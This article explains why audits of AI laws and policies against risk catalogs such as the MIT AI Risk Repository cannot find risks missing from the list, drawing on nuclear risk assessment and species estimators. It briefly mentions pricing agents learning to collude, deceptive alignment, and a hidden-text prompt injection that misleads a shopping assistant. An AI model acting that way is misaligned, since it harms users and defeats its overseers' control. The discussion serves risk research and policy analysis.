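# Why audits of AI risk coverage miss risks that no catalog lists yet

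## What coverage audits and AI risk catalogs are

A coverage audit checks a set of documents or institutions against a list of risks to see which of those risks they address. For AI, the documents are mostly laws, regulations, standards and AI companies' safety policies. The list is a risk catalog, a structured list of AI risks usually compiled from earlier lists, incidents or policies. A coverage audit is also called a gap analysis, because most readers want to find the gaps, meaning the risks that few of the documents address.

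An auditor chooses a list of risks and a set of documents, scores each document against each risk, and reports the risks with low scores as gaps. In one small audit, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent governance documents from 0 to 3 against 29 kinds of risk, which required 609 judgments. The documents included the European Union's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety. Franklin gave credit for what a document makes mandatory and at most a 1 for aspirational language in a preamble, preferring to undercount coverage rather than overcount it. A more generous auditor using the same documents and list would have found fewer gaps.

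Larger audits need a longer list of risks, more documents and a faster way of scoring. Several large audits from 2025 and 2026 take their list from the MIT AI Risk Repository and their documents from an archive called AGORA, and use a language model to assign scores on a three-point scale.

### The list: the MIT AI Risk Repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) built a catalog by collecting the existing classifications of AI risk and sorting their contents under one scheme. They did this because, in their view, researchers, companies and regulators use the same word for different risks and different words for the same one. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

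They searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for work that combined terms for AI, for risk or harm, and for a framework, taxonomy or review. The search, the citations they followed and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two team members screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from a reader's decisions which records are likely to be relevant and shows those first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when they were unlikely to find more relevant ones, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Only 21 of the 43 came from the database search, while 13 came from following citations and 9 from experts. By December 2025, experts had recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74.

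The team copied each risk from these frameworks in its original wording, which produced 1,725 entries. This total doesn't equal the number of separate dangers, because an entry may be a broad heading such as "privacy risks" or a narrower item beneath it, and a danger that ten frameworks describe can appear ten times.

Slattery and colleagues then sorted the entries into categories using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers start with an existing scheme and revise it as they go. They started with a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and co-authors, which divides the risks of language models into six areas. The team sorted entries into it, changed or added categories for those that did not fit, and sorted again until the scheme could hold all the relevant entries. The entries that most often did not fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on their security,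 and competition between developers or other failures to govern the technology. The finished scheme has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, which are the categories that an audit scores. The table below lists the subdomains in shortened form, in the order used on the Repository's public website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

| Domain | Categories (subdomains) |
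|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
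| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralization; inequality and decline in employment quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

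A second scheme in the Repository sorts the same entries by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. The audits use the first scheme.

The team sorted 1,506 of the 1,725 entries into the 24 categories. The others had too little detail or did not describe a risk. When an entry suited several categories, the team put it in the most relevant one, and usually one person decided. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way, and that starting from someone else's scheme gives the result a particular "lens". The second limitation seems more important, because the first six headings came from a taxonomy written for chatbots, and risks from anything else AI systems do had to fit under those headings or be given a new one.

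Slattery and colleagues also checked each source framework against the finished list. The frameworks cover 8 of the 24 categories on average, with a range of 1 to 20. This is the best argument for pooling them, because an auditor who used one typical framework as the list would have had no score for two thirds of the Repository's categories.

Catalog makers also use sources other than earlier catalogs. Some start from policy. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) derives its list from the EU AI Act, after four raters classified 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Others start from incidents, the recorded cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) uses a language model to help sort these incidents by risk. Expert judgment is a third source, and it entered the Repository through the 40 documents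 that experts recommended.

### The documents: AGORA

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and at Purdue University built the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA). According to Arnold, Schiff and colleagues in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, they built it because no public compilation of AI rules was systematic enough to analyze. AGORA opened in July 2024 with several hundred documents and now has more than a thousand.

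The archive includes only documents that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. It excludes bills that mention AI only in their introductory findings. It also excludes general laws, even those that greatly affect AI, so the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is not in the archive, though a regulation applying that Act to discriminatory AI would be. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the group within CSET that maintains the archive, says in its *Documentation* that it excludes general laws because the body of older law with some relevance to AI is potentially unbounded.

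Three further features affect any count made with AGORA. The archive includes proposals as well as enacted law, and it leans heavily towards the United States, where it aims to include every federal bill within its scope since 2020. It also splits very large statutes into separate documents. The annual defense authorization act, for example, runs to hundreds of pages mostly unrelated to AI, and AGORA divides it into a series of documents, so this one act may count many times.

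Human annotators apply AGORA's own 77 tags, which cover topics such as risks, harms and policy tools. A different team later added the scores against the MIT categories.

### The score: none, minimal or good

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) ran the pilot in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. According to CSET, they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA. An update in 2026 raised the total above 1,000. Six documents provide weak evidence that a thousand classifications are reliable, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way.

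*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for scoring how well a document covers a risk. A document gets a 1, "no coverage", if it does not mention the risk. It gets a 2, "minimal coverage", if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and offers no specific measures against it. A 3, "good coverage", requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, which typically take a paragraph or more. A note clarifies that the document has to address the risk itself. For example, a law that sets up an oversight board does not cover the category "governance failure" unless it describes how such boards might fail.

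Hung and colleagues applied these scores to 684 U.S. federal documents. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act, establishes an AI training program for federal purchasing staff. The category "AI welfare and rights" concerns the ethical treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, including what rights they might have, and the scorer looks for any passage on that subject. Teaching purchasing staff about AI is a different subject, so the Act scored 1, as did the other 683 documents. It would have scored 2 if it had contained a sentence acknowledging that agencies might one day buy systems whose welfare matters. It would have needed something like a paragraph requiring agencies to assess the question before a purchase, and saying how, to score 3.

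The line between 2 and 3 is harder to draw. Arnold and colleagues quote a clause that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. For the category "unfair discrimination", this clearly scores above a 1. The clause is a single sentence, which suggests a 2, but it sets a specific measure, and the definition of a 2 excludes those. The law would score a 3 if it also had provisions on who may conduct the audit and what it must examine. If it had nothing else on the subject, it would fit neither definition, and the model would still have to give it a number.

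The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to credit documents full of governance language with coverage they do not have, and it advises reading the scores only as broad patterns. If that is right, a score of 1 is more trustworthy than a 2. The definitions may also have been mixed up. The Repository's paper and website number the fraud and cyberattack categories in opposite order, and the appendix to the audit by Hung and colleagues pairs each category's name with the other's definition. If the model used those mismatched definitions, the two categories' scores may be swapped.

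### From scores to gaps

With 684 documents and 24 categories, Hung and colleagues had 16,416 scores to summarize. They reduced them to two figures per category. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention the risk, which means a score of 2 or 3. Depth is the share of those mentioning documents that reach a 3. If *N* is the number of documents, *m* the number that mention a risk and *g* the number with good coverage, then

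breadth = *m* / *N* and depth = *g* / *m*.

Environmental harm, for instance, has 38 mentions, which gives it a breadth of 5.6 percent. Two of those mentions are good, so its depth is 5.3 percent. AI welfare has no mentions, so its breadth is zero and its depth is undefined.

An auditor needs some idea of how much coverage there should be before calling a low figure a gap, because many documents have good reason to omit most risks. A law on training purchasing staff, for example, doesn't need to address toxic content. Hung and colleagues took their standard from a Delphi study, which surveys experts anonymously over several rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing the others'. Its 272 experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each of the 24 risks, from 1 to 5. To calculate the divergence, the audit rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts the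 sector's share of attention, which is the proportion of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Finance appears in 20 percent of the documents on fraud, so if it had the top vulnerability rating, which rescales to 1, the divergence would be 0.8.

That number can't be interpreted on its own. Experts rated most sectors as at least moderately vulnerable, and no sector appears in close to all of the documents, so the calculation produces a shortfall for most pairs. Hung and colleagues therefore use the results to rank sectors. They add that a high divergence does not prove a lack of regulation. Banks in particular are subject to a great deal of general law, which AGORA leaves out.

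## Why an audit cannot find a gap outside its list

The scores in a coverage audit form a table with a row for each category and a column for each document. If *L* is the set of categories on the list, and the auditor reports a gap wherever a category's breadth falls below some threshold *t*, then

gaps = {*c* in *L* : breadth(*c*) < *t*}.

Every gap the audit finds is therefore a category already in *L*. Using more documents, a stricter scoring rule or a higher threshold can change which categories count as gaps, but it cannot add a category to *L*.

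If two countries have identical AI laws, an auditor who checks them against the same 24 risk categories will produce identical tables. This is true even if the categories include every serious risk in one country, while companies in the other have started using AI in a way that creates a serious risk outside those categories, which no law addresses. Nothing in either table would lead the auditor to suspect an omission, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the table to learn whether the list is complete.

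### Missing, merged and late categories

A list can fall short in three ways. Suppose a country has ten AI laws, and an auditor checks them against five risk categories: privacy, discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and unsafe medical advice.

A missing category is a risk with no entry on the list. Several large landlords in this country let AI systems set their rents, and the systems learn to keep prices high together. None of the five categories covers price-fixing, so the audit would report neither a gap nor coverage for this practice, whether all ten laws ignored it or banned it.

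A merged category joins several risks in one entry, so an auditor can mistake coverage of one for coverage of all. "Fraud" here includes cloned voices that imitate relatives, fake invoices and invented job applicants. Six of the ten laws address cloned voices and three others address fake invoices. The category's breadth, the share of laws that mention any of its risks, is therefore 90 percent, even though no law addresses invented job applicants.

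The general rule is simple. Let *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ be the shares of documents that address each of the *k* risks in a category. If a document counts towards the category when it addresses any of them, the category's breadth *b* satisfies

max(*b*₁, …, *b*ₖ) ≤ *b* ≤ min(1, *b*₁ + … + *b*ₖ).

The breadth *b* of a merged category is at least that of its best-covered risk. Every risk in the category must therefore have low coverage if *b* is low, but the worst-covered risk may have no coverage even when *b* is high.

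A late category is one that the catalog adds some time after someone first describes the risk, and that delay is the entry lag. Suppose a researcher shows in 2024 that hidden text on a web page can make an AI shopping assistant buy the wrong goods, and the catalog adds an entry for this in 2026. Audits in 2024 and 2025 have no row for it. The 2026 audit reports a gap that readers may think is new, although it is two years old. Until the catalog changes, a late category is also a missing one, but it is easier to fix than a gap left by a risk nobody has described. An auditor could have found the shopping risk by reading the 2024 research, whereas someone would first have to discover the undescribed risk.

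The MIT AI Risk Repository merges some distinct risks into broader categories. One of its 74 source frameworks, published in 2023 by Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker, is about AI's harms to nonhuman animals. Slattery and colleagues placed everything they sorted from it under "environmental harm", a category defined with the examples of data centers' energy use and hardware's footprint. A law that limited data centers' electricity use could score well on this category without protecting any animals on automated farms. Lethal autonomous weapons had their own category in the team's second draft, but in the final scheme they share one with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. AI systems' ability to develop other AI systems appears only as one item in a broad category of dangerous capabilities.

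### Broad categories, fixed lists and "other" entries

Merging hazards into broad categories reduces the number of missing categories, because a broad category can include hazards that nobody foresaw. A new way of attacking AI systems, for example, would fit under "security vulnerabilities and attacks" without any revision to the catalog. But this replaces missing categories with merged ones. In the extreme case, a catalog with the single category "harm from AI" would have no missing categories, and an audit using it would find no gaps, because nearly every AI law would cover that category.

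Breadth also doesn't help much with risks that cross categories. Slattery and colleagues expect new risks to emerge where their domains meet, for example when developers combine language models with robots. Such a risk might belong to both human-computer interaction and system safety. Since each risk goes into only one category, it would become a small part of one of them.

Another defence of a fixed list is that it allows comparison over time. If an auditor adds five categories between 2025 and 2027, the number of gaps may rise by five even though the laws have not changed. But with a fixed list, the auditor measures progress only on the risks listed in 2025. Average breadth could climb from 40 to 60 percent while a new and more serious risk went unaddressed. An auditor can add new categories and still compare results over time by reporting the old categories separately.

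A third suggestion is to add an "other" entry. The Repository's second scheme, which sorts risks by cause, already allows "other" as an answer to each of its three questions. "Other" accounts for 20 percent of the answers about who causes the risk, 30 percent of those about intention and 25 percent of those about timing. Early drafts had separate codes for risks with several causes and for unclear descriptions, but the coders noticed that "ambiguous" was mixing vague descriptions with risks that came from something other than humans or AI, such as aliens, which one paper mentioned. They eventually put all of these under "other" to keep the scheme simple, so the large shares don't mean that the team found many new kinds of cause.

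An "other" entry ensures that every risk has a place and leaves material that someone can reread, but it does not show how many new risks that material contains. In a coverage audit, a document would score on the "other" row if it addressed a risk missing from the list. Zeros across the row could mean either that there were no such risks or that there were many and lawmakers had ignored them all.

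The most promising alternative is for coders to read the laws without a list, write down every risk they find, and only then compare the results with the catalog. The Repository's entries for competitive pressure and governance failure began in a similar way, as risks that did not fit the original scheme. In an audit, this method could find risks that lawmakers noticed before catalog makers did.

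Reading the audited documents more openly still has the same limit as the "other" entry. Coders can find a risk in a set of laws only if at least one of the laws mentions it. They can therefore find unlisted risks that have some coverage, but not those with none, which are the most complete gaps.

### The completeness problem in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a plant will have a serious accident by listing the ways one could happen and adding up their calculated frequencies. According to a history published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials at its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely but lacked the data and methods to prove it. By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had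 developed suitable tools. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually known as WASH-1400.

The study combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from something that goes wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. The NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, covers these diagrams. A fault tree starts from the failure of a system and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Analysts use fault trees to estimate the probabilities at the branches of the event tree.

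Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. Together they contribute one core melt per million reactor-years. If *f*ᵢ is the frequency of initiating event *i* and *p*ᵢ is the probability that it leads to a core melt, the total is

*F* = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ.

An initiating event that is not among the *n* on the list adds nothing to *F*, however dangerous it is. Leaving events out can only make the estimate too low, and the sum does not show by how much. A coverage audit has the same problem when a row is missing.

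In 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They also found it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing the trees. In their view, the important question is whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. Any result remains open to revision and to doubt about its completeness.

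After reading the criticisms, the reviewers did not accept the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added a negligible amount to the total risk. They could not say whether the overall estimate was too high or too low, because some of the study's other assumptions were cautious. For example, it ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident. But they were certain that the study understated its margins of error. After the review, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

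WASH-1400 regained its reputation because of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, a valve there stuck open and leaked coolant, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and a reactor partly melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study's list was incomplete, but it included these risks, and the regulator had given them too little attention. So incompleteness is not a reason to avoid making lists or auditing with them.

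The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines completeness uncertainty as uncertainty from risk contributors that the model does not include. It distinguishes this from uncertainty about the numbers in a model and uncertainty about how to model something. The report revises the NRC's 2009 guidance and was still the latest revision the NRC listed in August 2026.

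Analysts know about some omissions. They may have no earthquake model for a particular plant, or they may have skipped fires caused by earthquakes because they believed the contribution was tiny. Other omissions occur because nobody has recognized a failure mechanism. For known omissions, analysts can extend the model or carry out a bounding analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to check whether the omitted item could matter. If even the pessimistic figure is small, they can leave the item out. But Drouin and colleagues state that this works only for known omissions, because analysts cannot make pessimistic assumptions about a hazard they have not identified. For unknown omissions, they rely on other protections, such as safety margins. For example, a thicker containment wall helps against accidents that nobody has thought of as well as those on the list.

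AI rules can contain general protections, such as a duty to report any serious incident or to keep the ability to switch a system off. These protections tend to add little to a document's score in a coverage audit, because under scoring criteria like those of Hung and colleagues, a document scores only if it addresses the named risk itself. An audit may therefore miss an unlisted risk and undervalue the rules most likely to help with it.

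Nuclear analysts can also compare their total with experience. If reactors have run for a combined *n* years without a core melt, the true rate is below about 3/*n* per reactor-year with 95 percent confidence. For 600 reactor-years, the upper limit is one in 200. The limit applies to core melts from every cause, listed or not, because any of them would have ended the run. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that event trees could ever justify high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience. Coverage auditors have no total to compare with experience, because they count how many documents address a risk, not how much harm occurs.

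This kind of analysis is also harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers can draw a power system as generators, lines and breakers and combine the failure rates of the parts. A modern AI system does not divide into parts like this, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. They propose that assessors derive hazards from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, instead of starting from commonly cited dangers. This could well identify hazards that no existing catalog contains. However, the method still starts from a list, in this case of system features, and Wisakanto and colleagues say that no current method can completely guarantee safety. For unforeseeable risks, they recommend leaving an ample buffer in the assessment, similar to a safety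 margin in nuclear engineering.

### Estimating how many risks no list contains

Even if auditors cannot name the missing risks, they might be able to estimate how many there are. Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey several sites on an island, because they never see every species. They use the number of species they saw only once or twice to estimate how many they missed. If many species turn up at just one site, others probably turned up at none.

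The Chao2 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, makes this precise. With lists of risks in place of sites, let *Q*₁ be the number of risks found in exactly one list and *Q*₂ the number found in exactly two. Then

unseen ≈ *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂).

In an invented example where 40 risks appear in only one list and 20 appear in exactly two, the estimated number of risks missing from every list is 40² / (2 × 20) = 40.

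The formula comes from a short argument. Suppose there are *m* independent lists, and risk *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of appearing in any one of them. The expected number of risks in no list is the sum of (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵐ over all risks. The expected values of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are similar sums, of *m* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵐ⁻¹ and of ½*m*(*m* − 1) *p*ᵢ²(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵐ⁻². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, connects the three and gives

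expected unseen ≥ ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × (expected *Q*₁)² / (2 × expected *Q*₂).

With many lists, the factor (*m* − 1)/*m* is almost 1 and can be dropped. The estimator gives a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. When *Q*₂ is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so statisticians use the variant *Q*₁(*Q*₁ − 1) / (2(*Q*₂ + 1)).

The supplementary tables in the paper by Slattery and colleagues show which of the 24 categories each framework mentions, so anyone can apply the estimator to the Repository. Two frameworks mention AI welfare, the rarest category, and five mention multi-agent risks, the next rarest. No category appears in only one framework, so *Q*₁ is zero and so is the estimate. The first edition of the Repository, from 2024, also gives an estimate of zero, though the calculation differs slightly.

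| Edition | Frameworks | Categories | In exactly one framework (*Q*₁) | In exactly two (*Q*₂) | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2024) | 43 | 23 | 1 (AI welfare) | 0 | 0 |
| Current (2026) | 74 | 24 | 0 | 1 (AI welfare) | 0 |

The 2024 estimate, a minimum of zero missing categories, was useless as a warning. The team later added a category for multi-agent risks, which are mentioned in five frameworks, all added to the Repository after the first 43. The new category was still consistent with the estimate, because a minimum of zero allows for any number of missing categories.

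The zero is an artefact of how the team made the categories. They revised the scheme until it could hold every relevant risk, merging rare risks with common ones in the process. A risk that only one framework described would normally become part of a larger category that dozens of frameworks mention, so it would no longer count towards *Q*₁. Similarly, an ecologist who recorded only "birds", "mammals" and "insects" would find all three at almost every site and wrongly conclude that the island had no undiscovered animals.

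Using the original entries instead of the categories gives an absurdly high estimate. The team copied each of the 1,506 sorted entries from a single framework, so if every entry counts as a separate risk, *Q*₁ is 1,506, *Q*₂ is zero, and the variant formula gives about 1.1 million unseen risks. Estimates from the same database can therefore range from zero to more than a million, depending on how finely one divides it. A usable estimate would require people to decide which entries describe the same danger, without sorting them into predefined categories.

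That would still leave the assumption that the lists are independent. Risk frameworks draw on one another, unlike ecologists' sites. Of the 74 in the Repository, 20 are narrative reviews or surveys and another 7 are systematic reviews, so their contents come largely from earlier work. Laura Weidinger is the lead author of three of the 74. Her 2021 and 2022 frameworks cover the same 13 categories, and her 2023 framework adds two more.

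Copying risks from one list to another lowers the estimate. In the invented case above, suppose that 20 of the 40 risks found in only one list are copied into one other list. *Q*₁ is then 20 and *Q*₂ is 40, so the estimate falls from 40 to 20² / (2 × 40) = 5. The lists appear far more complete, although nobody has discovered a new risk. The Repository's rules for choosing frameworks may have a similar effect, because they exclude work on a single type of risk or a single sector, which is where an unfamiliar danger might appear first.

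Better data could reduce all of these problems except the last. A risk that depends on technology nobody has imagined has zero probability of appearing in any current list, just as a species that has not yet reached the island leaves no tracks at any site. In the derivation above, each such risk adds one to the true number of unseen risks and nothing to *Q*₁ or *Q*₂. The minimum is still valid, but it stays the same however many such risks there are.

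*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Chao2 can at best help with risks that somebody could have written down but the list makers happened to omit. For the unimagined ones, the paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate their likelihood and cost. U.S. insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta. Each new scenario turns an unimagined event into an imagined one that a catalog can include, though Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process cannot remove the uncertainty about what remains.

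## What published audits show about dependence on the list

In the October 2025 pilot of the MIT and CSET mapping, Mylius and colleagues found that the AGORA documents gave the least coverage to AI welfare, multi-agent risks, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Multi-agent risks come from interactions between AI agents, systems that use tools, software or other systems to pursue a task over many steps. For example, two companies' pricing agents might learn to collude, or one agent's mistake might spread to others that rely on its output.

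The April 2026 update covered more documents. A third-party summary of the report by Mylius and colleagues says the team also replaced a five-point scale with the current three-point one and changed the model's instructions to reduce overconfident scoring. AI welfare still came last and multi-agent risks second to last, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The result therefore does not seem to depend much on the scale or the exact set of documents, but it does depend on the list, because the first edition of the Repository had no category for multi-agent risks.

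### When the multi-agent category appeared

The first edition, from August 2024, had 23 categories, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025). The pilot in October 2025 used 24. The release history in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) doesn't mention the new category, but it lists only two releases between those dates, in December 2024 and April 2025.

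April 2025 is the more likely date. In its notes to the December release (*Repository Updates*, 2024), the MIT AI Risk Repository team planned to add frameworks and adjust definitions every quarter, and described a major update as a "stretch goal" for 2025. The April release added nine frameworks and about 600 entries, roughly twice as many entries as the December release took from 13 frameworks.

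The release history does not include a reason for the new category either. But Slattery and colleagues revise their scheme when entries do not fit it, and they added all five frameworks that mention multi-agent risks after the first edition. They therefore probably found these risks in the new material and had no suitable category for them.

If Mylius and colleagues had run their pilot with the 2024 list, it would have had no category for multi-agent risks. Going by the order in the April 2026 results, the three least-covered categories would have been AI welfare, devaluation of human effort and power centralization. The laws would have covered collusion between agents just as little, but the audit would not have reported that gap.

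The present list still has a similar omission. It has a category for agents that interact with one another but none for a single agent acting alone. Suppose a state law required an agent to get its user's approval before spending the user's money. The model might classify this law as covering "loss of human agency and autonomy" or "overreliance and unsafe use", or neither. In any of these cases, nobody could use the results to count the laws that address the risks of single agents.

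Listing a category doesn't guarantee that it is measured well, either. Governance failure was among the most-covered categories in both the pilot and the update. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier page of results, warns that the language model did not interpret this category well enough for its high rank to be reliable.

### Counts from 684 federal documents

Hung and colleagues give exact counts for U.S. federal documents, enacted and proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The table shows the two categories mentioned in the most documents and the five mentioned in the fewest.

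| Category | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 |
| Inequality and decline in employment quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

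Nine documents mention multi-agent risks and one of the nine covers them well, which gives a depth of 11 percent. One more document with good coverage would raise that to 20 percent, so the depth figure means little. The breadth figure is more reliable, because the category would still rank near the bottom if a few documents were misclassified.

These counts do not independently confirm the MIT and CSET mapping, because Hung and colleagues used a subset of the same archive and the scores that the same model had already assigned for the same 24 categories. If the model tends to miss passages about interacting agents, all three results share the error.

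More than five of the six years covered came before April 2025, when the Repository probably gained its multi-agent category. A 2020 bill that doesn't cover interacting agents lowers the breadth just as much as one from late 2025, although its drafters had far less reason to consider them. Counting only recent documents would be a fairer test of whether lawmakers are responding.

Hung and colleagues suggest that multi-agent risks get little attention because they are new and highly technical, and because it is unclear who is accountable when agents cause harm. They also point out that experts consider several sectors highly vulnerable to these risks, which makes the low count more worrying. But the experts rated only the same 24 categories, so the comparison leaves out any unlisted risk, even one that worries them.

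### The sector scores with and without AI welfare

Hung and colleagues combine the divergences for individual risks into one score for each sector. As before, a sector's divergence on risk *i* is its rescaled vulnerability *v*ᵢ minus its share of attention *s*ᵢ. The sector's score, which they call its composite attention divergence, is the root mean square of these differences over the 24 categories:

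score = √[((*v*₁ − *s*₁)² + … + (*v*₂₄ − *s*₂₄)²) / 24].

Squaring gives more weight to large mismatches. A sector with a divergence of 0.4 on every risk scores 0.4, while a sector with the same average divergence, but with 0.8 on half the risks and zero on the rest, scores 0.57. Squaring also removes the sign, so getting too much attention relative to vulnerability raises a sector's score just as getting too little does. A high score is evidence of a mismatch, but seeing its direction requires looking at the individual risks.

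A second score accounts for depth of coverage. It replaces *s*ᵢ with √(*s*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ′), where *D*ᵢ′ = 0.1 + 0.9*D*ᵢ and *D*ᵢ is the proportion of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that have good coverage. In the earlier example of finance and fraud, the simple divergence was 0.8. The new divergence would be 0.86 if none of the relevant documents had good coverage and 0.67 if half did. Without the constant 0.1, a sector with a hundred brief mentions would get the same result as a sector with none.

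Finance diverges most on the first score, and finance and health care diverge most on the second. Experts gave finance the top median rating for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30 percent of the documents on each of the seven risk domains mention finance.

No document mentions AI welfare, so a sector's share of the documents that mention it is zero divided by zero. Hung and colleagues set the share to zero, which makes the divergence equal to *v*. They then repeat the analysis without the category to see whether this choice affects the results.

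It has little effect on the rankings. On the first score, the information sector swaps places with the adjacent trade, transportation and utilities sector, and finance remains first. On the second, the information sector swaps with national security, which is also adjacent, and the order of the lowest sectors changes slightly. Halving the constant from 0.1 to 0.05 has a similarly small effect, with health care and national security swapping places.

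The formula explains why the change is so small. If *R* is a sector's score from the other 23 categories and *v* is its rescaled rating for AI welfare, the score with AI welfare included is

√[(23*R*² + *v*²) / 24].

Suppose a sector's score without the AI welfare category, *R*, is 0.400. Experts rated some sectors 3 out of 5 for AI welfare, which rescales to 0.5 and raises the score to 0.405. They rated others 1, which rescales to zero and lowers the score to 0.392. Differences this small can change the order only of sectors that were nearly tied. Hung and colleagues write that the category raises all the composite scores, but compared with leaving it out, it raises only those where the rescaled rating, *v*, is greater than *R*, and it slightly lowers the score of any sector rated 1.

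This check might seem to show that the audit does not depend much on its list. For the ranking of sectors, that is probably true. But the same averaging would also hide a serious omission. Imagine adding a 25th category to which experts consider a sector extremely vulnerable and which no document mentions, the worst result the method allows. A sector that scored 0.40 before would now score

√[(24 × 0.40² + 1) / 25] = 0.44.

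A stable sector score is therefore poor evidence that the list is complete.

The ranking of risks, however, depends on which categories are on the list. Without AI welfare, the least-covered category would be multi-agent risks, and without both, it would be the devaluation of human effort. Only one of the Repository's first 43 frameworks mentioned AI welfare, the least-covered category in the audit. If the team had missed that framework, the first edition would probably have had no category for AI welfare.

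### Two subjects that fitted none of Franklin's categories

The 21 governance documents in Franklin's audit averaged 0.64 out of 3. Even the best-covered of the eight domains, alignment and control, averaged 1.04, and a 1 means that a document mentions a risk without providing for it. Eleven of the 29 categories scored near zero in all the documents. These included safeguards against people losing their skills and monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals.

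A policy's average score depends on how finely the list divides each subject. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the dangers of more capable models, averaged 2.3 on alignment and control and 0.3 on economic and systemic risks. If a list had six categories for alignment and control and two for economic and systemic risks, and each category scored its domain's average, the policy would average 1.8. If those numbers of categories were swapped, the same policy would average 0.8, even if neither list omitted any risks.

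Franklin also found that autonomous agents and international coordination during an AI crisis did not fit cleanly into any of the 29 categories. Agents are the clearer omission. International coordination may have been merged into a broader category rather than left out, because the list already included "crisis coordination mechanisms", one of the eleven categories with scores near zero.

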